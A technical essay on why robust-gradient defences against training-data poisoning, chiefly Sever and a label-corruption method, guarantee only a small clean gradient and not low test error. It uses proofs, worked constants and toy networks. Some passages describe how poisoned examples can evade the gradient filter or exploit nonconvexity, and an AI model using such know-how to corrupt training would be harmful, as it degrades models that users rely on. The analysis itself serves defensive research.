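# Why approximate stationarity of the clean loss does not guarantee low clean test error

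## From a small gradient to a low test error: the inferences involved

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes particular mistakes or many mistakes. An ordinary training step averages the gradients of all the examples, and a few planted examples can shift that average a lot. One family of defences replaces the average with an estimate that a minority of bad examples can shift only a little. For neural networks, the proofs behind these defences usually show that training ends where the gradient of the loss on clean data is small. But users care about how often the model errs on new, clean inputs. Getting from a small gradient to a low error rate takes three inferences, and only one of them is safe.

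### Training and its three scores

A model has parameters w, a list of numbers that runs to millions or billions in a modern network. A loss function penalises each prediction: almost nothing for a confident right answer, a lot for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the average loss L, which is the direction in parameter space of steepest increase, and steps the opposite way:

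w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent makes the same update using the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step. Where the gradient is exactly zero, gradient descent does not move, whether the point is a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point.

The clean training loss is the average loss over the uncorrupted training examples. The clean population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the uncorrupted distribution. We can estimate it from held-out data but cannot compute it exactly. The clean test error is the share of fresh uncorrupted examples that the model misclassifies. The model's confidence strongly affects both losses but not the test error.

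Two differences link the losses. The optimisation gap is the clean training loss minus its smallest possible value. The generalisation gap is the clean population loss minus the clean training loss. By plain algebra,

population loss = smallest possible training loss + optimisation gap + generalisation gap.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) start from a similar identity in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* and observe that earlier work on robust distributed learning concentrated on the optimisation part. A proof that covers only that part does not bound the generalisation gap.

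### The attacker and the robust gradient

In the standard contamination model, the attacker inspects all n clean examples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary examples in their place. With 50,000 training images and a contamination fraction ε of 1%, the attacker can replace up to 500 images. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model and contrast it with Peter Huber's older model, in which the attacker only adds points and cannot look at the clean ones first.

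Every training example has its own gradient at the current w, and the clean gradient is the mean of the gradients of the clean examples. Estimating it from a corrupted set is therefore a robust mean estimation problem. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses this observation to build a defence with guarantees that extend to neural networks. In one dimension, the median works. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate can leave an error of order ε√d, which is far too large for a network with millions of parameters. Newer estimators use the fact that outliers can shift the mean far only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which increases the spread of the gradients in that direction. They find the direction of greatest spread, discard some of the points furthest out along it, and repeat until the spread looks normal. The remaining error does not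 grow with d.

The error in the estimated clean gradient does not shrink to zero with more data if ε stays fixed. Suppose that, along one direction in gradient space, the clean gradients follow one of two distributions. Under A, they are all 0. Under B, a share just under ε of them equal σ/√ε and the rest are 0. Both distributions have variance at most σ², but their means differ by about σ√ε. An attacker who faces B can replace the few large values with zeros, which produces exactly the data A would have produced. Any estimator must then return the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least about σ√ε/2. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 0.05, however many examples are drawn and corrupted in this way. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error is in general at least of order σ√ε when the clean distribution is only known to have bounded covariance, and of order ε even when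 it is a well-behaved Gaussian.

A γ-stationary point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of the loss has norm at most γ. Suppose training stops where the robust gradient estimate has norm γ₀ and lies within b of the true clean gradient. By the triangle inequality, the clean gradient then has norm at most γ₀ + b. Even if γ₀ is zero, such a defence can guarantee only that this norm is at most b. The theorem in *Sever* has this form, with an error term of order σ√ε. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that theorists settle for stationarity because finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general.

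Inferring a low test error from a small clean gradient takes three steps: from the small gradient to a low clean training loss, from the low training loss to a low population loss, and from the low population loss to a low test error.

### From population loss to test error

This link holds, and the proof takes a few lines. Take two classes, with label y = +1 or −1, and a model that outputs a score whose sign is its prediction. Call y times the score the margin m. The model errs when m ≤ 0. The logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, is

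ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

If m ≤ 0 then e^(−m) is at least 1, so a misclassified example costs at least ln 2, about 0.693. A correctly classified example costs something above zero. Averaging over the population, the loss is at least 0.693 times the share of mistakes, which rearranges to

test error ≤ population loss / 0.693.

A population loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a test error of at most about 10%. The same inequality holds for the multiclass version of the loss. When an example is misclassified, some wrong class gets at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one gets at most 1/2 and the loss on that example is at least ln 2.

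A model can have a low test error even when its population loss is large. A model that misclassifies 1% of inputs, each with a margin of −50, has a population loss of at least 0.5, for which the inequality allows a test error of 72%. The inequality is also less informative when the labels are noisy, because no model then has a population loss near zero. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for that case. If the labels follow a logistic model, the test error exceeds the best achievable error by at most √2 times the square root of the excess population loss. An excess loss of 0.005 then adds at most ten percentage points to the best achievable error.

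### From the gradient to the training loss

Whether a small gradient implies a low training loss depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if it lies on or above each of its tangent lines, like a single bowl. Take a convex curve f of one variable with its minimum at w*, and stand at some w where the slope is at most γ in size. The tangent at w lies below the curve everywhere, including at w*, so

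f(w) − f(w*) ≤ |f′(w)| · |w − w*| ≤ γ · r,

where r is the distance to the minimum. With a slope of 0.1 and a minimum no more than 2 away, the optimisation gap is at most 0.2. *Sever* contains the many-dimensional version: for convex losses on a domain of radius r, the gap is of order (σ√ε + γ)·r. The factor r matters. A slope of 0.01 that continues for 100 units adds up to a whole unit of loss, so even on a convex curve a small gradient needs a bound on distance to go with it. If the curve also bends upwards everywhere by at least some amount ξ (strong convexity), the distance drops out and the gap is at most γ²/2ξ.

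Now take a curve with two valleys:

f(w) = (3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32) / 10

The loss has slope 1.2·w(w − 1)(w + 2), which is zero at exactly three points. The global minimum is at w = −2, where the loss is 0. There is a much shallower local minimum at w = 1, where the loss is 2.7, and a local maximum between them at w = 0, where it is 3.2. All three points are γ-stationary for every γ. The loss is not convex, since the curve falls far below its tangent at w = 1 on the left. Gradient descent with small steps converges to 1 from any positive start and to −2 from any negative one, so each side of 0 is a basin, a region from which training leads to the same minimum. A better gradient estimator doesn't help, because w = 1 is still stationary when b = 0 and γ = 0.

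Neural networks have nonconvex losses, and both good and bad stationary points also occur in models closer to practice. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, study a simplified transformer that predicts the next token from patterns in the text before it. The correct rule looks back over a fixed number of tokens. They construct parameter settings that implement cruder rules with a shorter look-back, and prove that the gradient at these settings vanishes in the limit of long sequences and large parameters. Because this is the gradient of the population loss, more clean data would not move the model away from these settings. For poisoned training, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that an attacker can exploit nonconvexity to make provably convergent aggregation rules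 converge to ineffective models.

### From training loss to population loss

A model that minimises its training loss may still do badly on fresh data, even when the loss is convex and there is no attacker. Wu and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a convex problem, with noisy labels and at least as many features as examples (2,000 and 1,000 in their illustration). Such a model is overparameterised and can fit every training example whatever its label. Some direction in parameter space therefore separates the training set perfectly, and gradient descent eventually moves along one such direction without limit.

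If we scale the weights by a factor s, the loss on a training example with positive margin m becomes ln(1 + e^(−sm)), which falls to zero as s grows. The loss on a fresh example that the model gets wrong, with margin −m, becomes roughly sm, which grows without bound. Because the labels are noisy, there are always some of these examples, so the training loss and its gradient go to zero while the population loss goes to infinity.

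Since test error ignores the scale of the weights, it does not blow up in the same way, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can even approach the best possible value. For a broad class of these problems, though, they prove that every model that fits the training set perfectly has an excess test error of at least order 1/√(ln n) with n examples. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. Gradient descent with a well-chosen early stop needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. However, the stopping time in their theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows what the best stop could achieve but not how to find it. The implicit bias of training, meaning which of the many perfect fits it reaches, then matters a great deal.

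When an attacker is present, similar guarantees on training loss can come with different guarantees on new data. Boudou and colleagues compare two kinds of attack on distributed training, where n workers each compute gradients on their own data and f of them misbehave. A poisoned worker follows the protocol on corrupted data, while a Byzantine worker can send any vector. Earlier work had found similar guarantees on training loss for both, so they looked instead at stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A small value forces the expected generalisation gap to be small. For convex losses and a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent gradients, poisoning worsens stability by a term of order f/(n − f). Byzantine workers worsen it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third or more of the total. Below a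 third, the paper has no strong lower bound. The results concern convex losses, so they carry over to neural networks only by analogy.

### Accurate models far from any stationary point

Conversely, a model can be good without being near a stationary point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* tracked gradient norms through several standard training runs. On the small image set CIFAR-10 and on the language model BERT, the norm fell under good optimisers, as theory predicts. On GPT-2 it hardly fell although training kept making progress, and on the large image set ImageNet it rose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, likewise found that the training loss of large networks levels off while the gradient stays away from zero.

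Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 from four different starting points. The weights followed quite different paths, but test accuracy settled to the same distribution in all four runs.

Recent language models fit the pattern. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports that the gradient norm rose over the second half of training in a 120-million-parameter model, and the technical report on the much larger *K2-V2* (2025) describes a norm that stayed above its initial level throughout. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training logs usually record the gradient on the current batch, where sampling noise can keep the norm up even if the full gradient is small.

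The size of a gradient also depends on the scale of the weights, which may have no effect on test error. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights just before them, so multiplying those weights by c > 0 leaves every prediction the same. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so doubling the weights halves the gradient with respect to them without changing the test error. For those layers, a model can meet a stricter γ simply because its weights have grown.

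## What the Sever theorem proves for a neural network

Sever is a good test case for these inferences because Diakonikolas and colleagues prove its main theorem without assuming convexity and write that the method "handles non-convex models such as neural networks". But the theorem proves less about a neural network than that quotation suggests, because of both its conclusion and its assumptions.

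### The algorithm

Many robust-gradient defences correct the gradient at every training step. Sever lets ordinary training run to completion and examines the gradients only at the end. The user supplies σ, a bound on how much clean gradients vary, and any learner that stops at a γ-stationary point of the average loss it receives. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train on the current set S of examples. Call the resulting parameters w.
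2. Compute every example's gradient at w and subtract the mean gradient over S. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix G, with one column for each of the d parameters.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of G, which is the direction along which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the average score is below a fixed multiple of σ², stop and return w. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, discard every example that reaches it, and train again on the rest.

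(The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof needs the average and σ².)

This is the variance-based filtering described earlier, applied after training. The random threshold makes the chance of removal proportional to the score, so an example with half the top score has a 50% chance of being removed. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that whenever the variance is above the stopping level, the poisoned examples account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

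The number of poisoned examples still in the set plus the number of clean ones already removed starts at no more than εn and does not grow on average, so with probability 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. With 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned (ε = 1%), Sever could therefore remove up to 5,000 clean images and still satisfy this bound.

### The theorem and its hidden constant

The main theorem (Theorem 2.1) has two conditions. Both must hold at every parameter setting w in the region that training may explore.

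- The covariance condition: the gradients of the clean training examples have variance at most σ² in every direction.
- The sample-gradient condition: the gradient of the clean training loss lies within σ√ε of the gradient of the clean population loss.

Under these conditions, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-stationary point of the clean population loss with probability at least 9/10. The error term does not contain d.

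Take σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Then σ√ε is 0.1, but the O(σ√ε) bound hides a constant that the paper never computes. It can be estimated roughly by adding up the errors in the proof. The sample-gradient condition contributes σ√ε. Losing up to 10εn clean examples can move the mean by another σ√(10ε), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Up to εn poisoned examples may survive, but the filter stops only once the variance is below about 12σ² in every direction, which limits their effect on the mean to roughly σ√(12ε). These add up to about 7.6σ√ε, and averaging over the smaller set that remains raises the total to nearly 10σ√ε. The proof thus supports a gradient bound of about 1 rather than 0.1. That is as large as the standard deviation that the covariance condition allows for a single clean example's gradient along one direction. The true error may be far smaller, since this estimate takes the worst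 case at each step. One lemma also needs at least two thirds of the examples to remain, which the proof guarantees only for ε up to about 3%.

The bound also includes the learner's γ. In the ImageNet runs described earlier, the gradient norm rose during training, so γ may be the larger term for a large network.

The theorem is harder to apply to networks than it looks, partly because its definition of a stationary point is weaker at the edge of the allowed region. There, it requires only that no direction that stays in the region lowers the loss faster than γ. If the loss is −w on the interval from 0 to 10, then w = 10 counts as stationary although the slope there is −1.

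The covariance condition is also hard to satisfy. Even for linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues find that the variance of the gradients can grow with the squared distance from the best parameters, so they have to let σ grow with that distance. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer contains the weights of the other layers as factors, so no single σ works for all parameter values unless the weights are bounded.

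### Where the proof uses convexity

For convex losses, a corollary derives the earlier bounds on excess loss from the theorem. The corollary's proof shows where convexity is needed. Let γ′ = γ + O(σ√ε) be the theorem's bound, and let R be the distance from Sever's output w to the population minimiser w*. Let g(t) be the population loss at distance t from w along the straight line to w*.

At the start, g′(0) ≥ −γ′, because w is γ′-stationary and so the loss cannot fall faster than γ′ in any direction. At the end, g′(R) ≤ 0, because w* is a minimum. The proof now uses convexity in a single line: "the derivative of g is increasing". The slope therefore stays between −γ′ and 0 all the way along, and integrating it gives

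L_pop(w) − L_pop(w*) ≤ γ′R.

Since R is at most twice the radius r of the region, this matches the earlier bound of order (σ√ε + γ)r.

Under strong convexity, the slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance. It starts no lower than −γ′ and ends no higher than 0, so the line is at most γ′/ξ long and the loss falls by at most γ′²/(2ξ) along it. Up to constants, this is the corollary's bound of O((σ²ε + γ²)/ξ).

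With γ′ = 0.1, the bound on excess loss is 1 at a distance of 10, but only 0.01 under strong convexity with ξ = 0.5. With γ′ = 1, the figure tallied above, the two bounds become 10 and 1. Both exceed 0.693, the logistic loss of a binary classifier that gives each class a probability of one half, so neither bound would rule out a useless classifier of this kind.

The same argument fails for the two-valley loss from the previous section, on the path from the poor minimum at w = 1 to the global minimum at w = −2. The slope g′ is zero at both ends, but without convexity it need not stay between its end values. It rises to about 0.76 as the path climbs the ridge, then drops to about −2.5 on the way down into the deeper valley. The excess loss at w = 1 is 2.7 although γ′ is 0. For a nonconvex loss, the theorem holds for whichever stationary point the learner returns, and it has no term that depends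 on the loss there.

### From the training gradient to the population gradient

Sever's conclusion is about the population loss only because of the sample-gradient condition. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, write out the underlying inequality:

‖∇L_pop(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇L_pop(w) − ∇L_train(w)‖ + ‖∇L_train(w)‖.

Training makes the last term small. The middle term must be small at every w at once, because training chooses w after seeing the data and a guarantee for a w fixed in advance would not cover that choice. Statisticians call this condition uniform convergence of gradients.

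Diakonikolas and colleagues show that their conditions hold with high probability once n is of order dL²/(σ²ε), up to a logarithmic factor, where L is the maximum distance between any single example's gradient and the population gradient. With a million parameters, ε = 1% and L = σ, that is 100 million examples. But L = σ is optimistic. If the gradients vary equally in all d directions, L is at least σ√d, and the requirement rises to at least d²/ε, or 10¹⁴ examples.

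Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the proof misapplies a concentration inequality, and they add a term of order dL⁴/σ⁴ to the required sample size. The original sample size may well be correct, because the disputed step concerns squared quantities between 0 and L², and the multiplicative Chernoff bound for such variables seems to give exactly the probability that Diakonikolas and colleagues claim. Either way, the required sample size grows at least in proportion to d.

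Better algorithms can reduce this requirement but not remove it. Gao and colleagues reach the same σ√ε corruption error with n of order d/ε, for convex population losses. They also prove that for some convex problems every algorithm has an excess population loss of at least order

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)),

where D is the diameter of the region. With a million parameters and 100,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 3.2, against 0.1 for √ε. This lower bound describes the hardest problems of its kind, so a particular network may do much better.

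A network with more parameters than examples can still have a weaker guarantee. A lemma in the appendix of the Sever paper uses the covariance condition and replaces the population loss with the clean training loss. The sample-gradient condition then holds trivially because it compares the clean training gradient with itself. The lemma guarantees only that Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-stationary point of the clean training loss.

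σ² has to bound the variance of the gradients within the training sample, which can be much larger than the population variance. For Gaussian gradients with equal variance in every direction, the largest sample variance in any direction is, by random matrix theory, about (1 + √(d/n))² times the population variance, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that factor is about 30. Real gradients tend to concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces the effect.

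A small training gradient does not guarantee a small population gradient. In the overparameterised logistic regression that Wu and colleagues analysed, the training gradient vanishes as the weights grow, but the gradient on each misclassified fresh example does not shrink, so the population gradient stays away from zero.

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) gives conditions under which the two gradients are close. If the gradients have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and the second derivatives are regular enough, the gap is at most of order √(p log n / n) everywhere in a ball of parameter space, for p parameters and n examples. With the constant set to 1, a model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples has a bound of about 0.12, comparable to Sever's σ√ε in the example above. For a model with a million parameters and 50,000 examples,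 the bound is about 15, which is too large to be useful.

Mei and colleagues prove a stronger result when the population loss has no flat directions at its stationary points. Once n exceeds order p log p, the stationary points of the training loss then correspond one to one with those of the population loss, minima to minima and saddles to saddles. Any bad minima of the population loss therefore have counterparts in the training loss. Requiring no flat directions excludes most modern networks. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its incoming weights by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes no prediction, and the loss is flat along that curve. For p larger than n, Mei and colleagues also require a penalty on the weights and a true parameter vector with only a few nonzero entries.

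*Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) bounds the gap using the norms of the weights and inputs, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n however many parameters there are. Its smooth examples have one linear layer. One passes w·x through a smooth curve such as the logistic function and measures squared error, which makes the loss nonconvex. The paper shows that this population loss satisfies gradient domination, which rules out bad stationary points, so any algorithm that reaches a small training gradient also reaches a low population loss.

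That is close to what a defender would want for a deep network. However, Foster and colleagues also prove that dimension-free rates are impossible in the worst case even for a single ReLU unit. A dimension-free rate requires an extra assumption on the data distribution.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy handle some losses with kinks by comparing the gradients of smoothed versions, which differ by order √(d/n) up to a logarithm. Their method requires the loss to become convex when a large enough parabola is added. A single ReLU unit can violate this, as in the loss (1 − max(0, w))². Its slope drops from 0 just left of w = 0 to −2 just right of it, and adding a parabola cannot remove that drop. None of these three results covers a deep ReLU network with more parameters than examples.

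### The experiments use convex losses

Diakonikolas and colleagues test Sever on two kinds of model. One is ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Their poison is designed to make the fitted weights zero, so that the model always predicts zero. On a drug discovery dataset with 3,084 training points and 410 features, Sever's mean squared test error with 10% poison was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines. The error without poison was 1.23.

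The other model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)). On spam detection with Enron emails, Sever's test error with 1% poison was at most 7.34% over all the attacks tried. The baselines had errors between 13.43% and 20.48%, and the error without poison was 3%. On synthetic data with up to 3% poison, the strongest attack against Sever raised its error from 5.8% without poison to 9.05%. Under another attack, with 1.5% poison, a baseline that discards high-loss examples had an error above 30%.

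Both losses are convex. Ridge regression adds a weight penalty to the squared error, which makes it strongly convex, and the hinge loss is the larger of zero and a linear function of w. The learner can therefore find the global minimum in each round. The experiments test the convex corollary and provide no evidence about which stationary point a nonconvex learner would reach.

The experiments suggest that Sever can work well outside the conditions its guarantee covers. The spam task has 5,116 features and 4,137 training examples. The paper's guarantee for linear classifiers assumes a sample size of order d/ε, which here is more than 500,000 examples before the logarithmic factor. The tested version also differs from the one in the proof because it discards a fixed fraction of examples, those with the highest scores, in each round, for a fixed number of rounds.

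With 3% poison and only two rounds of Sever, the error on the spam task reached 13.53%, and six of the 48 attacks did unusually well. In these attacks, the poisoned model classified some poisoned emails correctly. The hinge loss is flat for an example that the model gets right by a sufficient margin, so these emails had zero gradient and Sever did not flag them. After Sever removed other poisoned emails and retrained, the model began to misclassify the remaining ones, and their scores rose sharply. A third round reduced the error on all six attacks to at most 7.4%.

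Retraining exposed these emails because a linear model could not keep fitting them once the filter had removed the other poisoned emails. An overparameterised network can. If it fits every training example closely, including the poisoned ones, all the gradients are near zero, so all the scores are tiny and the filter stops in the first round. The clean training gradient is then small, as the theorem guarantees, but the network has memorised the poisoned examples.

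### Guarantees for deep networks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) try to extend robust gradients to deep networks in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*. They point out that Sever's matrix G is too large to use. With 60,000 examples and a million parameters, it has 60 billion entries, or 240 gigabytes at four bytes each.

The alternative from Liu and colleagues assumes that the attacker can change labels but not inputs. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs (the output gradient) multiplied by the derivative of those outputs with respect to the parameters. Changing a label alters only the output gradient, which has as many entries as the network has outputs. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the output gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label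 vector. In each batch, Liu and colleagues drop the examples with the largest output gradients and average the gradients of the rest.

Liu and colleagues prove that at some step of training, not necessarily the last, the expected clean gradient norm is at most of order ε√q, where q is the number of outputs. This dependence on ε is better than Sever's √ε, but the result assumes a weaker attacker. Like Sever's, the bound is on stationarity, and they only hypothesise that a smaller clean gradient leads to better generalisation.

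The constants can be worked out from their lemma. Let C bound the derivative of the outputs, and let k be the largest output gradient among the clean examples. After the filter, the lemma bounds the estimation error by

Ck(3ε − 4ε²)/(1 − ε) + Ck·ε/(1 − ε) = 4εCk.

With 1% of the labels corrupted, the bound is 4% of Ck. Once ε reaches 25%, it is no better than the bound for an estimator that always returns zero, because no clean example's gradient can exceed Ck.

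All their classification experiments corrupt at least 25% of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels replaced at random, their method reached 79.4% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 63.2% for standard training. With 70% replaced, it reached 58.4%, compared with 24.1%. The theorem cannot explain these large gains at such high corruption rates. Dropping the examples with the highest loss reached 77.8% and 56.2% on the same two tasks, so most of the improvement did not depend on their gradient filter. Their regression experiments on face images start at 10% corruption, where the bound is 0.4Ck. With the signs of 10% of the targets flipped, the method explained 88% of the variance in clean test targets, compared with 80% for standard training.

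## Small examples of stationary points with very different losses

Sever and the method of Liu and colleagues both come with a bound on the norm of the clean gradient. Some examples small enough to check by hand show that such a bound may barely restrict the clean loss. In the first few, the training loss and the population loss are the same function, so more data would not help.

### Two weights and one target

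Take a model with two weights, u and v, that predicts uv·x from a single number x. Each input is +1 or −1 and the target y equals x. Since x² = 1, the squared-error loss is the same on every example, seen or unseen:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

This is a two-layer network with one unit per layer and no activation function. The norm of its gradient is

‖∇L‖ = |uv − 1| · √(u² + v²).

The norm is small when uv is close to 1, as the defender wants, but also when both weights are close to 0. In the last column of the table, the sign of the prediction is the predicted class, and an output of zero counts as an error.

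| u | v | Gradient norm | Loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.14 | 0.0055 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

With σ = 1 and ε = 2%, σ√ε is also about 0.14. A gradient-norm guarantee of that size allows all four models, although the loss in the second row is about 90 times the loss in the first. The gradient norm also does not measure progress in reducing the loss. As u and v grow together from 0.1 to 0.946, the loss decreases throughout, but the gradient norm rises from 0.14 to 0.54 and then falls back to 0.14.

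The origin is a saddle point, because the loss falls along the line u = v and rises along the line u = −v. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) points out that this loss has no spurious local minimum, meaning a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum. Without an attacker, gradient descent with small steps ends at the origin only if it starts exactly on the line u = −v. Starting from u = v = 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, it reaches u = v = 0.946 after about 340 steps.

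### The same predictor with different gradients

The predictions depend only on the product uv, so the pairs (0.949, 0.949) and (10, 0.09), which both have a product of 0.90, have the same loss of 0.005. Their gradient norms, however, are about 0.13 and 1.0. A defender who accepts any model with a clean gradient norm of at most 0.14 would reject (10, 0.09) and accept (0.1, 0.1), whose loss is about 100 times higher.

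We could also train the product p = uv directly. The loss is then ½(p − 1)², which is convex. Its slope is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −1 at p = 0, so p = 0 is far from stationary. The stationary point at u = v = 0 exists only because we parameterized p as a product of two weights.

ReLU networks have the same freedom, through the rescaling of units described earlier. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that, for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, this rescaling preserves exact critical points and local minima as long as no unit's incoming weights are all zero. It does not preserve approximate stationarity, because the gradient norm changes with the scaling factor. Rescaling also changes every example's gradient, and therefore Sever's σ. A value of γ therefore means little unless we also know the scale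 of the weights.

In the two-weight model, rescaling can make the gradient norm arbitrarily large but cannot reduce it below |p − 1|·√(2|p|). The gradient with respect to weights before a normalisation layer has no such lower bound, because it keeps shrinking as the weights grow.

### Bounded losses

The logistic loss keeps growing as a mistake becomes more confident. When labels may be wrong, a bounded loss looks attractive because a single example can then cost only so much. One such loss is

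ℓ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m),

where m is the margin. It runs from nearly 1 for a confident mistake to nearly 0 for a confident right answer, and its slope is −ℓ(1 − ℓ), which is never larger than ¼ in size.

On the same data, a model with one weight that predicts wx has margin w on every example. At w = −10 it gets every example wrong, with a loss of 0.99995. At w = 10 it gets every example right, with a loss of 0.000045. The slope is −0.000045 at both points, so the gradient norm does not distinguish a perfect classifier from one that is always wrong. With the logistic loss, the gradient norms do differ, because the slope at w = −10 is about −1.

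The loss still falls as w rises, so w = −10 is not exactly a stationary point. But with a step size of 1, gradient descent takes about 22,000 steps to bring w from −10 to 0, compared with 11 under the logistic loss.

The bounded loss also makes Sever's covariance condition easy to meet. For a linear classifier on inputs of norm at most 1, no example's gradient has norm above ¼ at any weights, so the condition holds everywhere with σ = ¼. The theorem then applies, given enough examples. With ε = 1%, its error term σ√ε is 0.025, more than 500 times the gradient norm of the model that gets every example wrong. The theorem holds here, but it does not rule out a test error of 100%.

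### Inactive ReLU units

A ReLU unit has zero gradient whenever its input is negative. Ding and colleagues give a very simple example, the single-unit loss (1 − max(0, w))² from the previous section. For every w below 0, the loss is 1, the slope is 0, and no nearby point has a lower loss. The global minimum is at w = 1, where the loss is 0.

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, prove that this can happen at any width and for any linearly separable training set. Linearly separable means that some vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example. Their network has 2k ReLU units. It adds up the outputs of the first k units and subtracts those of the other k. Training minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and changes only the units' incoming weights. According to their Theorem 7, such a network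 always has a local minimum with a training loss above ½. They construct it as follows:

1. Pick a vector ŵ that is not orthogonal to any training input. If fewer than half of the inputs have ŵ·x < 0, use −ŵ instead.
2. Choose a number c so large that c|ŵ·x| exceeds |w*·x| for every training input.
3. Give the first k units the weights cŵ + w* and the other k units the weights cŵ − w*.

On an input with ŵ·x > 0, all the units are active. The cŵ parts cancel and the output is 2k(w*·x), so the margin is at least 2, and the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero. On an input with ŵ·x < 0, no unit is active, so the output is 0 and the hinge loss is 1, but the gradient is again zero. Since all these inequalities are strict, a small change to the weights leaves the loss unchanged, and the point is a local minimum. Its loss is the share of inputs with ŵ·x < 0, which is at least a half. If the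 inputs split evenly, the loss is exactly a half, not above a half as the theorem states.

The smallest case has two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and one unit of each kind. With w* = 1, ŵ = 1 and c = 3, the weights are 4 and 2, and the network computes max(0, 4x) − max(0, 2x). It outputs 2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so the loss is ½. Weights of 1 and −1 would fit both examples. Lowering only the second weight from 2 to −1 would also bring the loss to 0, but the loss stays at ½ until that weight passes 0. The loss is flat around the current weights, so gradient descent does not move.

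If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, some ŵ puts all of them on the inactive side. The network then outputs 0 on the whole training set, and the loss is 1. Every clean example's gradient is zero, so a better gradient estimator would not help.

### Leaky units and wider networks

A leaky ReLU outputs αz instead of 0 when its input z is negative, for some α between 0 and 1. With this change, Brutzkus and colleagues prove that every critical point is a global minimum, though the loss is still nonconvex. Moving the first k units' weights in the direction w* and the others' in the direction −w* raises the margin of every example, because each unit's slope is at least α. The loss therefore falls as long as any margin is below 1.

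The same argument gives a bound for approximately stationary points. If the output weights are ±1/√(2k), the scaling that Brutzkus and colleagues use for their convergence result, then at a γ-stationary point

share of training examples with margin below 1 ≤ γ‖w*‖/α.

The left side includes every misclassified training example, so here a small clean gradient does limit the clean training error. With ‖w*‖ = 10, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, at most 10% of the training examples can be misclassified. Raising γ to 0.14 makes the bound 1,400%, which is useless. The bound also becomes useless as α approaches 0 and the leaky unit turns into an ordinary ReLU.

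For leaky units, Brutzkus and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent on clean data reaches a global minimum after a number of updates that does not depend on the width. Their bound on the test error of the trained network shrinks roughly like (log n)/n with n examples.

For ordinary ReLU units, they find that the probability of reaching a global minimum depends on width. Their training set consists of d orthogonal unit vectors, all with label +1. If all k units with positive output weights start inactive on an example, they stay inactive on it, because updates from the other, orthogonal examples do not change their outputs on it. With random symmetric initialization, this happens to a given example with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With d = 1,000 and k = 7, it happens to about eight examples on average, and training ends at a spurious minimum with probability above 99%. With k = 18, training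 reaches a global minimum with probability above 99%.

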